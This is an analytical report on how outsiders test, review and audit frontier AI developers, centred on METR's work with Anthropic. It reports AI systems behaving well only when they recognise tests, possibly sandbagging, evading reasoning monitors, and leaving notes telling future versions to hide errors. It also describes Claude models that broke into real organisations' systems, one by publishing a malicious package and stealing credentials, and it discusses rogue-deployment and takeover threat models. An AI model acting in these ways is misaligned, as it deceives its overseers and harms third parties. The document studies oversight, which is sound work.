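Some outside tests do not assess alignment. METR (2026) had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and examined whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's own research. One of its five tasks was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, under tighter constraints than usual. METR said it had not assessed the model's alignment. Its public summary was the same text that appeared in Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic had been able to edit that text.

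Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) fairly describes the outside findings as consistent with the company's own conclusion about research speed. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is easier to misread. It mentions METR and another tester, Frontier Design, and in the next sentence calls the model the best yet on an automated alignment test, which Anthropic ran itself.

### Models that recognise a test

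Apollo and OpenAI have produced some of the best evidence that evaluation awareness changes how models behave. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company trained two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written rule against scheming before they acted. The researchers then measured how often the models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

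The models had also become more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these mentions from the reasoning and less common when they added some, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. At least part of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

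How often models voice this suspicion depends heavily on the model and the test. In the sabotage scenarios, Souly and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. In different tests, Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

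These are probably underestimates, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company conceded in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The same report raises the possibility of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release.

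### How little a clean result proves

Even if models never recognised tests, a test that found nothing would prove less than one might think. Let p be the probability that a model misbehaves in any single run. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result, testers can set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. This gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 500 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would misbehave in 6,000 of them.

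Now suppose that the model recognises a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs provide any evidence, so the limit rises to

3 / ((1 − a)·n)

If the model recognises half of the tests, 500 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 1.2%. If it recognises all of them, the runs set no upper limit on the rate. The problem is probably worse than the formula suggests, because the most tempting scenarios tend to be the easiest to recognise. Souly and colleagues accept that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it would not be caught, or might wait for a trigger that their scenarios did not include.

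None of this weakens a finding that a model misbehaved. A few confirmed attacks are enough to refute the claim that a model stays within its assignment, however many other runs were clean. An outside test is therefore much better evidence against an alignment claim than for one.

### Models already at work inside the company

Testing before release can also come too late to catch risks from a developer's own use of a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-5 widely when outside testers finished their work. In its 2026 index, the institute was still urging OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins.

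Outside testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 did not cover the company's newest model. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that early version was better at AI research than the released one. By the release, Anthropic was using a newer model internally, and METR estimated that AI was making the company's research and development about 1.9 times as fast. That newer model could affect Anthropic's later systems before any customer saw it.

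In a January 2025 note in its *Updates*, METR called pre-deployment testing an inadequate framework for managing AI risk. Such testing would probably be even less adequate at a dominant developer. Without competitors, the developer would have less reason to hurry its best model to market, and it could use the model privately for months before the release that prompts an outside test.

### Better tests

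Testers can more easily notice that a model suspects a test if they can read its written reasoning. In the UK study, GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the institute could not read its reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that it suspected nothing. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, and it credited OpenAI for not training against that reasoning, because such training would push a model to conceal its intentions.

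But models' written reasoning may be losing its value as evidence. The Decoder reports that in the 2025 study, Apollo and OpenAI found models using strange terms that were consistent but hard to interpret. A year later, according to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning in at least some tests.

More realistic tests also help. Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sends to the company's servers, and built a simulation to match. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from the simulation and one from the institute's real use of the tool, and asked which came from a test. On ordinary tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models spotted the sabotage scenarios more easily because the stakes were high. This may be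 partly unavoidable, since few people would yet trust a model with such work.

Another answer is to test at intervals, not only before a launch. METR reports that it ran one round of risk assessments in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. Its staff have also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their models at work. One employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and later an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR says both projects found new vulnerabilities. Attacking monitoring systems may be a better use of red-teamers' time than another test of a model that suspects it is being tested, because a monitoring system is unlikely to behave differently for outsiders.

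In November 2026 Apollo announced a pilot in which six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI and look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They will see results from training runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards the model received, and will be able to question intermediate versions. This will let them examine how a model develops, which they can't do by testing only the finished model. OpenAI itself discovered that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

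In the pilot, OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it makes the company look bad. The pilot is due to last four months and produce two public reports, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, but Apollo has not announced a start date.

### Compared with a real rival

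Of a rival's six functions, red teams are best at supplying different methods, as the UK institute did with Astra. They also have far more access to evidence than they did in 2024, and may see more of a specific model than a rival would. The developer still decides who gets that access and when.

Red teams have a weaker motive to find faults than a rival does. A good discovery helps a tester's reputation, but it doesn't win the tester any customers, and the developer might not invite the tester back.

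Outside testers would find it harder to match the developer's skill and resources if one company led alone. OpenAI had outsiders review its worst-case experiments on gpt-oss because few organisations beyond the major AI companies could have repeated them. Testers also use leading models to run simulations and grade the results. If one developer dominated, they would have to use either much weaker models or the developer's own, which might share the fault they were looking for.

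A red team can embarrass a company, but it cannot impose consequences by itself. Today that embarrassment might send some customers to a competitor, but a dominant developer's customers would have no comparable model to move to. If a red team found a serious fault in the only frontier model, people could only keep using it or go back to something much less capable.

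## What happens when outsiders check a developer's own risk assessment?

Even thorough testing may not show a red team how a company trained its model or how closely staff monitor the model's work. The developer's case that the model is safe depends on such facts, which it sets out in a risk report. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 and described the process in unusual detail, so its reviews are the best evidence of what an outside reviewer can correct.

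### The first review, in 2025

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for duties that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or distorting decisions inside a government. METR graded the three general claims they made about Opus 4. In the table, "sufficient" means METR found at most minor problems.

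| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 | Reasoning | Evidence | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Significant issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR began on 20 August, when a small team received a draft including the passages Anthropic planned to cut from the public version. Anthropic also shared sample data from earlier alignment tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Soon afterwards METR received a parallel review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Having that review probably saved METR time, but it made the two reviews less independent, because reviewers who have read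 someone else's list of problems tend to look in the same places.

These documents did not contain everything METR needed, so it sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend and asked whether Anthropic could confirm each one. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Another was that METR knew of every unusual technique that might make the model more capable. The answers remain confidential, but METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read them, presumably so that anyone who knew of a mistake could object.

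METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the checklist. A single interview offers little protection against a company that wants to mislead its reviewer.

The most valuable correction came from a follow-up question about whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to conceal its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that it might not have been and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest, but apparently nobody at the company had checked it carefully before METR's request.

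That training pressure also strengthened METR's main objection. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to be hiding dangerous motives, because it would have had to work out how to hide them without writing down its reasoning. METR replied that if training had made hiding a motive habitual, the model might not need to reason about it. The model might also recognise tests without writing that down, which would make the alignment tests Anthropic relied on heavily less reliable. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because of Opus 4's limited abilities and experience with earlier models, but neither reason will hold indefinitely as models improve.

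An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the published issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have been removed before publication.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut, and it accepted the company's reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. It considered only two kinds of redacted information important to its verdict: an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers. Readers could not see the computing estimate and had to rely on METR, which had no way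 to verify it directly and had to trust Anthropic.

### The reviews of 2026

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. One assessed the report as Anthropic first sent it in February, and the other assessed a revised version. METR recommended the first review to readers. Publishing both was an improvement on the 2025 review, which showed how many problems had been resolved but not what most of them were.

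METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and again doubted the tests behind that conclusion. Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there was more. METR had its own evidence, including the model's time horizon and early results from several unreleased tests, but it said its confidence also depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

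METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that METR's earlier research had found people poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a clerical slip that readers couldn't catch from the published totals alone.

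METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic prepared a revised version, but METR still judged in its updated review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

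In both March and May, METR's agreement depended partly on the model's record in public use. If a dominant developer kept its best model for internal use, there would be no such record, and a reviewer would have to rely much more on the company's own evidence.

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026, and METR reviewed the report's sections on misalignment and automated research, although the company's trust had not requested an outside review. METR published the misalignment review on 20 October and the automated research review on 5 November. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

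The November review contradicted Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up its research. In August the company had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared the public report with a private version and other confidential data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May METR had criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

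Outside reviewers can get a problem into a report, but they rely on the developer to fix it. In 2025, METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary pressure from graders on models' written reasoning, and welcomed the company's plans to do so. The problem reappeared in the August report, which, according to thezvi, disclosed that training had exposed this reasoning to a good deal of pressure from graders.

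### Assessments that METR designed

When METR reviews a risk report, it starts from the questions and evidence the developer chose, but in two other projects in 2026 it started from its own questions.

The first covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR published the results in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and confidential information about how its staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

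METR asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they might have a motive to try, and whether existing safeguards would leave them an opportunity. It drew on its own tests, what the companies told it, published research and an earlier exercise in which it had attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments very hard to shut down. It expected that to change considerably within months.

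This conclusion is less reassuring than "very low but not negligible", but the two do not conflict, because a small rogue deployment could fall well short of a catastrophe.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their confidential details METR could use in the public report. They saw a draft of that report a week before publication and could comment on it, but had no right to approve it.

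METR openly acknowledged the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could have withdrawn silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell from the report whether a company besides the four named took part and left. METR also chose not to contest some redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

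Some of these terms would work much less well with a dominant developer. With four companies taking part, METR can describe a sensitive finding without revealing which company it concerns. If only one company had models at that level of capability, readers would know which one it was. And if that company withdrew, METR would have nothing to publish about the most capable models.

METR's other project examined a single question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of AI. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November. According to METR's description, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too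 sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate drew heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

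According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the reason for the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. METR warned that the index might exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the following 12 months, but had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

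METR gave little weight to the most dramatic numbers it was shown. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that employees who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae, METR called these answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's speed is not the company's speed. In May, METR had rejected a staff survey that made the risk look smaller, so it was at least consistent in discounting these polls, which made the risk look larger.

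The public can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version also lacks METR's detailed description of the data it had seen. METR could say that redactions existed and that its findings depended on the redacted material, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

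Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his, and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that a full account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but a dominant developer could make it just as easily, perhaps about nearly everything that put it ahead.

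For now, readers can also compare METR's figure with what developers report. thezvi notes that it fits what both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own research. If one company led alone, no other developer would have comparable experience to check the figure against.

### An incident that an internal search missed

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in a simulated network and were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

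In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report had noticed an intrusion.

Anthropic was already discussing an outside review with METR. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found that the July search had missed a set of records from sessions with internet access. Anthropic says it had used AI agents for that search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The missed records included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude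 Cyber Incident*, from the security news site SecurityWeek, gives the same sequence of events.

METR did not find the incident, but its request for evidence led Anthropic to find it. A company that has to hand over a complete set of records can discover a gap it overlooks when searching only for itself. Anthropic also deserves some credit for disclosing the incident and notifying those affected.

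The fourth incident happened two months before METR's March review, in which METR drew some confidence from the absence of major incidents in the weeks since Opus 4.6's release. An early version of the same model had attacked a real target, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time. The attack took place in a test with the usual safeguards off, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use, and it was far from a catastrophe. But a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that someone has searched for them thoroughly. METR had made a similar point in 2025, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into recording incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

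Anthropic then widened its search considerably, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, although Claude was checking the work of other Claude models. Anthropic also tested a new set of monitors that read models' reasoning. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

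Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. Researchers tested this by editing the evidence in Mythos 5's transcript and restarting the model from various points. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had reasoned selectively in favour of finishing its task, and that the company's July claims about what its models believed had been too strong.

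Anthropic reached that harsher judgement before METR reported anything, but it knew METR would be reading the same transcripts, which may have encouraged it to be careful.

In its inquiry into the Claude incidents, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. In early December 2026, METR's home page listed a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack but no report yet on the Claude incidents.

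### Six people inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had become embedded evaluators, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. McCandlish said that the study of research speed was separate from this arrangement and began well before it.

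The main advance is METR's right to publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly object to a cut as long as it does not reveal the missing information. In the study of research speed, by contrast, Anthropic could remove anything.

Press accounts differ on how Anthropic restricts customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes all three as off limits to the METR team, while UA.News lists them as material that Anthropic may remove from publications. The difference matters for model architecture, because a reviewer who hasn't seen a model's design cannot judge whether it affects the risk. In its 2025 checklist, for instance, METR asked whether the model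 did a lot of computation that never appeared in its written reasoning.

Only METR has this degree of access, which is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

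Negotiations over these terms were difficult. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

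Some security specialists welcomed the arrangement, but Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Krell replied, in remarks published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He said six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would inevitably leave some unread. He wanted the team to grow as the models became more capable.

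The incident records support him. If the six spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's wider scan flagged, and each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would need nearly 13 years to read them all. A minute is also far too little time to review a run that may have lasted more than a day.

Random sampling would not help much either. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July search involved an intrusion. If reviewers read a randomly chosen fraction f of the runs, the probability that they see at least one of those six is

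1 − (1 − f)⁶

Reading 1,000 runs would give outside reviewers about a 4% chance, and they would need to read about 15,400 for an even chance. They will therefore have to let AI models do most of the reading, and the best models available to them are likely to be Anthropic's own.

But Krell's objection is stronger against a complete audit than against a small team that chooses its questions well. METR's best result in 2025 came from asking for more detail about one answer on a checklist, and the fourth incident surfaced because METR was due to receive a set of transcripts. An embedded team can ask many more such questions of many more people, and can follow up a concern the same day without negotiating for another document. Six people may be enough to find serious problems, though far too few to certify that none remain.

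Embedding reviewers also creates a security risk for the developer. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A dominant developer, with more secrets worth stealing, might cite such episodes to justify keeping reviewers out.

### How much of a rival's work this replaces

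These reviews come closest to matching a rival's access to evidence, and in some respects they exceed it. METR has seen Anthropic's unreleased models, internal surveys and training records, and has questioned its staff in private. A competitor does not normally have this access.

METR's methods are only partly independent of Anthropic's. METR chose the questions for the Frontier Risk Report and the study of research speed, but for the study it relied on Anthropic's data and Anthropic's version of a capability index. According to the excerpts that thezvi quotes, it also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Their help may have kept METR from misunderstanding the evidence, but it could also have led METR to take on some of their assumptions.

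A rival would also have more people and much more computing power than METR. METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, which is substantial for a non-profit but very small compared with a frontier developer's budget. It cannot train its own model to see whether a suspected fault appears. Its motive to find faults is professional rather than commercial, and it admits that its need for good relations with companies has influenced some of its decisions.

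So far, outside reviews have mostly led to changes in documents. Anthropic revised its reports, and METR gave its verdicts on the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 when the models were already in use. The study of research speed may test whether a review can do more. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, based on her reading of the study and Anthropic's scaling policy, the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against the policy, which leaves Anthropic to judge what METR's finding requires of it.

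Reviewers, like red teams, cannot supply the remaining function, a fallback.

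## What would a full audit of an AI developer involve?

METR negotiated the terms of its reviews with Anthropic and judged the company's reports largely by METR's own view of what counts as good evidence. An audit is more formal. Auditors examine the organisation as well as its models, apply a standard the developer did not write, and state how much confidence readers can place in the result.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how auditing could work for AI. Under its definition, auditors rigorously check claims about safety and security, with deep but secure access to non-public information. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a non-profit research institute that promotes such audits. Several of the other 47 authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that could carry them out, so they have some interest in the proposal's success.

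### Why auditors would examine the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour (including misalignment), failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. For each, auditors would examine the company's models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions about safety and how.

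Advocates of full audits want them to be broad because a finding can be correct about what the auditor examined and still give a false picture of the company. A developer has many models, including unfinished versions, internal research models and special versions for particular customers. An auditor could correctly conclude that the public model is under control and never see a riskier one that staff use internally. Results also go out of date when a company gives a model a new tool or relaxes a filter, even if the model stays the same. Strong protection of the public product is little use if thieves can steal the weights and run the model without safeguards.

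Suppose a developer has 20 internal versions of its models and one of them sabotages research. An auditor who examines three at random has a 15% chance of including that one. If the company chooses the three, the chance may be zero. To find out which models exist, auditors could use compute accounting, which means tracking how the company used its computing power and looking for large undisclosed training runs.

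Auditors would also need interviews with staff, incident reports and meeting notes. To protect its secrets, the company could have them work on its premises or on monitored devices, much as companies negotiating a merger let a small, isolated team read confidential files. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as a particular model version, and to lapse if any of them changes.

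### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Deception it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, including its reasoning; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Hardly any, because the auditor mostly believes the company |
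| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Parts of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; incident records; staff from several departments | Selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; training data; detailed computing records; internal messages about safety; any relevant employee | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
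| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Determined deception by a company with large resources, including fairly small hidden training runs |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among its first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were unsure about both dates.

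METR's embedded team at Anthropic probably goes beyond AAL-1 by these definitions. AAL-3 would require much more, including several accredited auditors and an oversight body that receives their unredacted reports.

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer could easily afford this, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It is harder to establish that the company has left nothing out, because someone can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

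The idea for AAL-4 comes partly from arms control, where each side has to assume that the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might one day need audits this strict to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

The UK's AI Security Institute has used simulations to test the claim "this model does not sabotage safety research". Brundage and colleagues define levels that imply two very different audits of this claim, though they do not work through this example.

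At AAL-1, a small team would have a few weeks for the audit. It would put the model in situations like the institute's, with safeguards on and off, and read its reasoning for signs of bad intent. The team could also compare versions from different stages of training to see whether misbehaviour had suddenly disappeared. It would read the company's description of how staff supervise the model's research and interview a few key people.

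The team would also ask whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and would largely have to accept the developer's answer. At best, the team could conclude that it had found no sabotage in its own scenarios in the time available. That conclusion would not cover other models inside the company.

At AAL-4, auditors would first use computing records to list every model that had worked on safety research, and check the hardware and logs to make sure the list was complete. They could search the training data for anything that rewarded concealment, and study the models' internal activity for signs of hidden aims. They could also follow real research as it happened and repeat some of the experiments without the models' help, to see whether the models had distorted the results. Several teams with no shared staff or tools would do this separately. The auditors would also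 make unannounced visits and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing.

A company would have almost no opportunity to lie to these auditors, but its model might be deceiving the company. If the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the company's evidence can be wrong even when it is genuine and complete. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. Most of what AAL-4 adds, such as hardware checks and surprise inspections, is meant to catch a dishonest company, and it is hard to see how these measures would expose a weakness that no alignment researcher knows about.

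### The developers' own account

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the industry's view of outside checks in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report came out five months before the proposal by Brundage and colleagues and explicitly excludes auditing.

The forum describes three functions for outside assessors. The first is confirmation, in which they check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing the design of those tests or examining the whole argument from results to conclusions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an example. The second is robustness, in which outsiders design their own tests or try to break a model's safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which specialists help the developer build its own tests, for instance on biological weapons, which is useful but closer to consultancy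 than to scrutiny.

The forum would leave developers with much more control than Brundage and colleagues would. In its account, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", give them only the minimum information necessary, and protect training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen an inquiry as problems emerged and, at the top levels, give them access to the data and weights. The forum also says a sufficiently independent internal team could do some of the open-ended testing, while Brundage and colleagues say internal teams are not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

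There are good reasons to let a developer influence when outsiders look, since it knows best when they would be early enough to get a badly designed test changed. But a developer that decides when and how deeply outsiders look can also steer them away from an awkward question. The forum admits that one of the main weaknesses of reviewing documents is that documents describe how safeguards should work, which may not be how they work in practice.

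### What companies have promised

Developers have since accepted the word "auditor". On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI in general.) It sets out four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
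2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. As the National Law Review points out, the accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how auditors should test a model, and companies need not publish the results.

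The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they will form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they aim for the board committee to have met. Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

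Under this timetable, an auditor hired on 31 December may have no finished standard to apply for a month, and may then have to apply one that the company wrote for itself. For now, the signatories have promised something closer to an invited review than to an audit. This could improve, because they also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

### What the law requires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require audits of AI developers. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the material it needs. Its report must cover the company's internal controls and recommend improvements.

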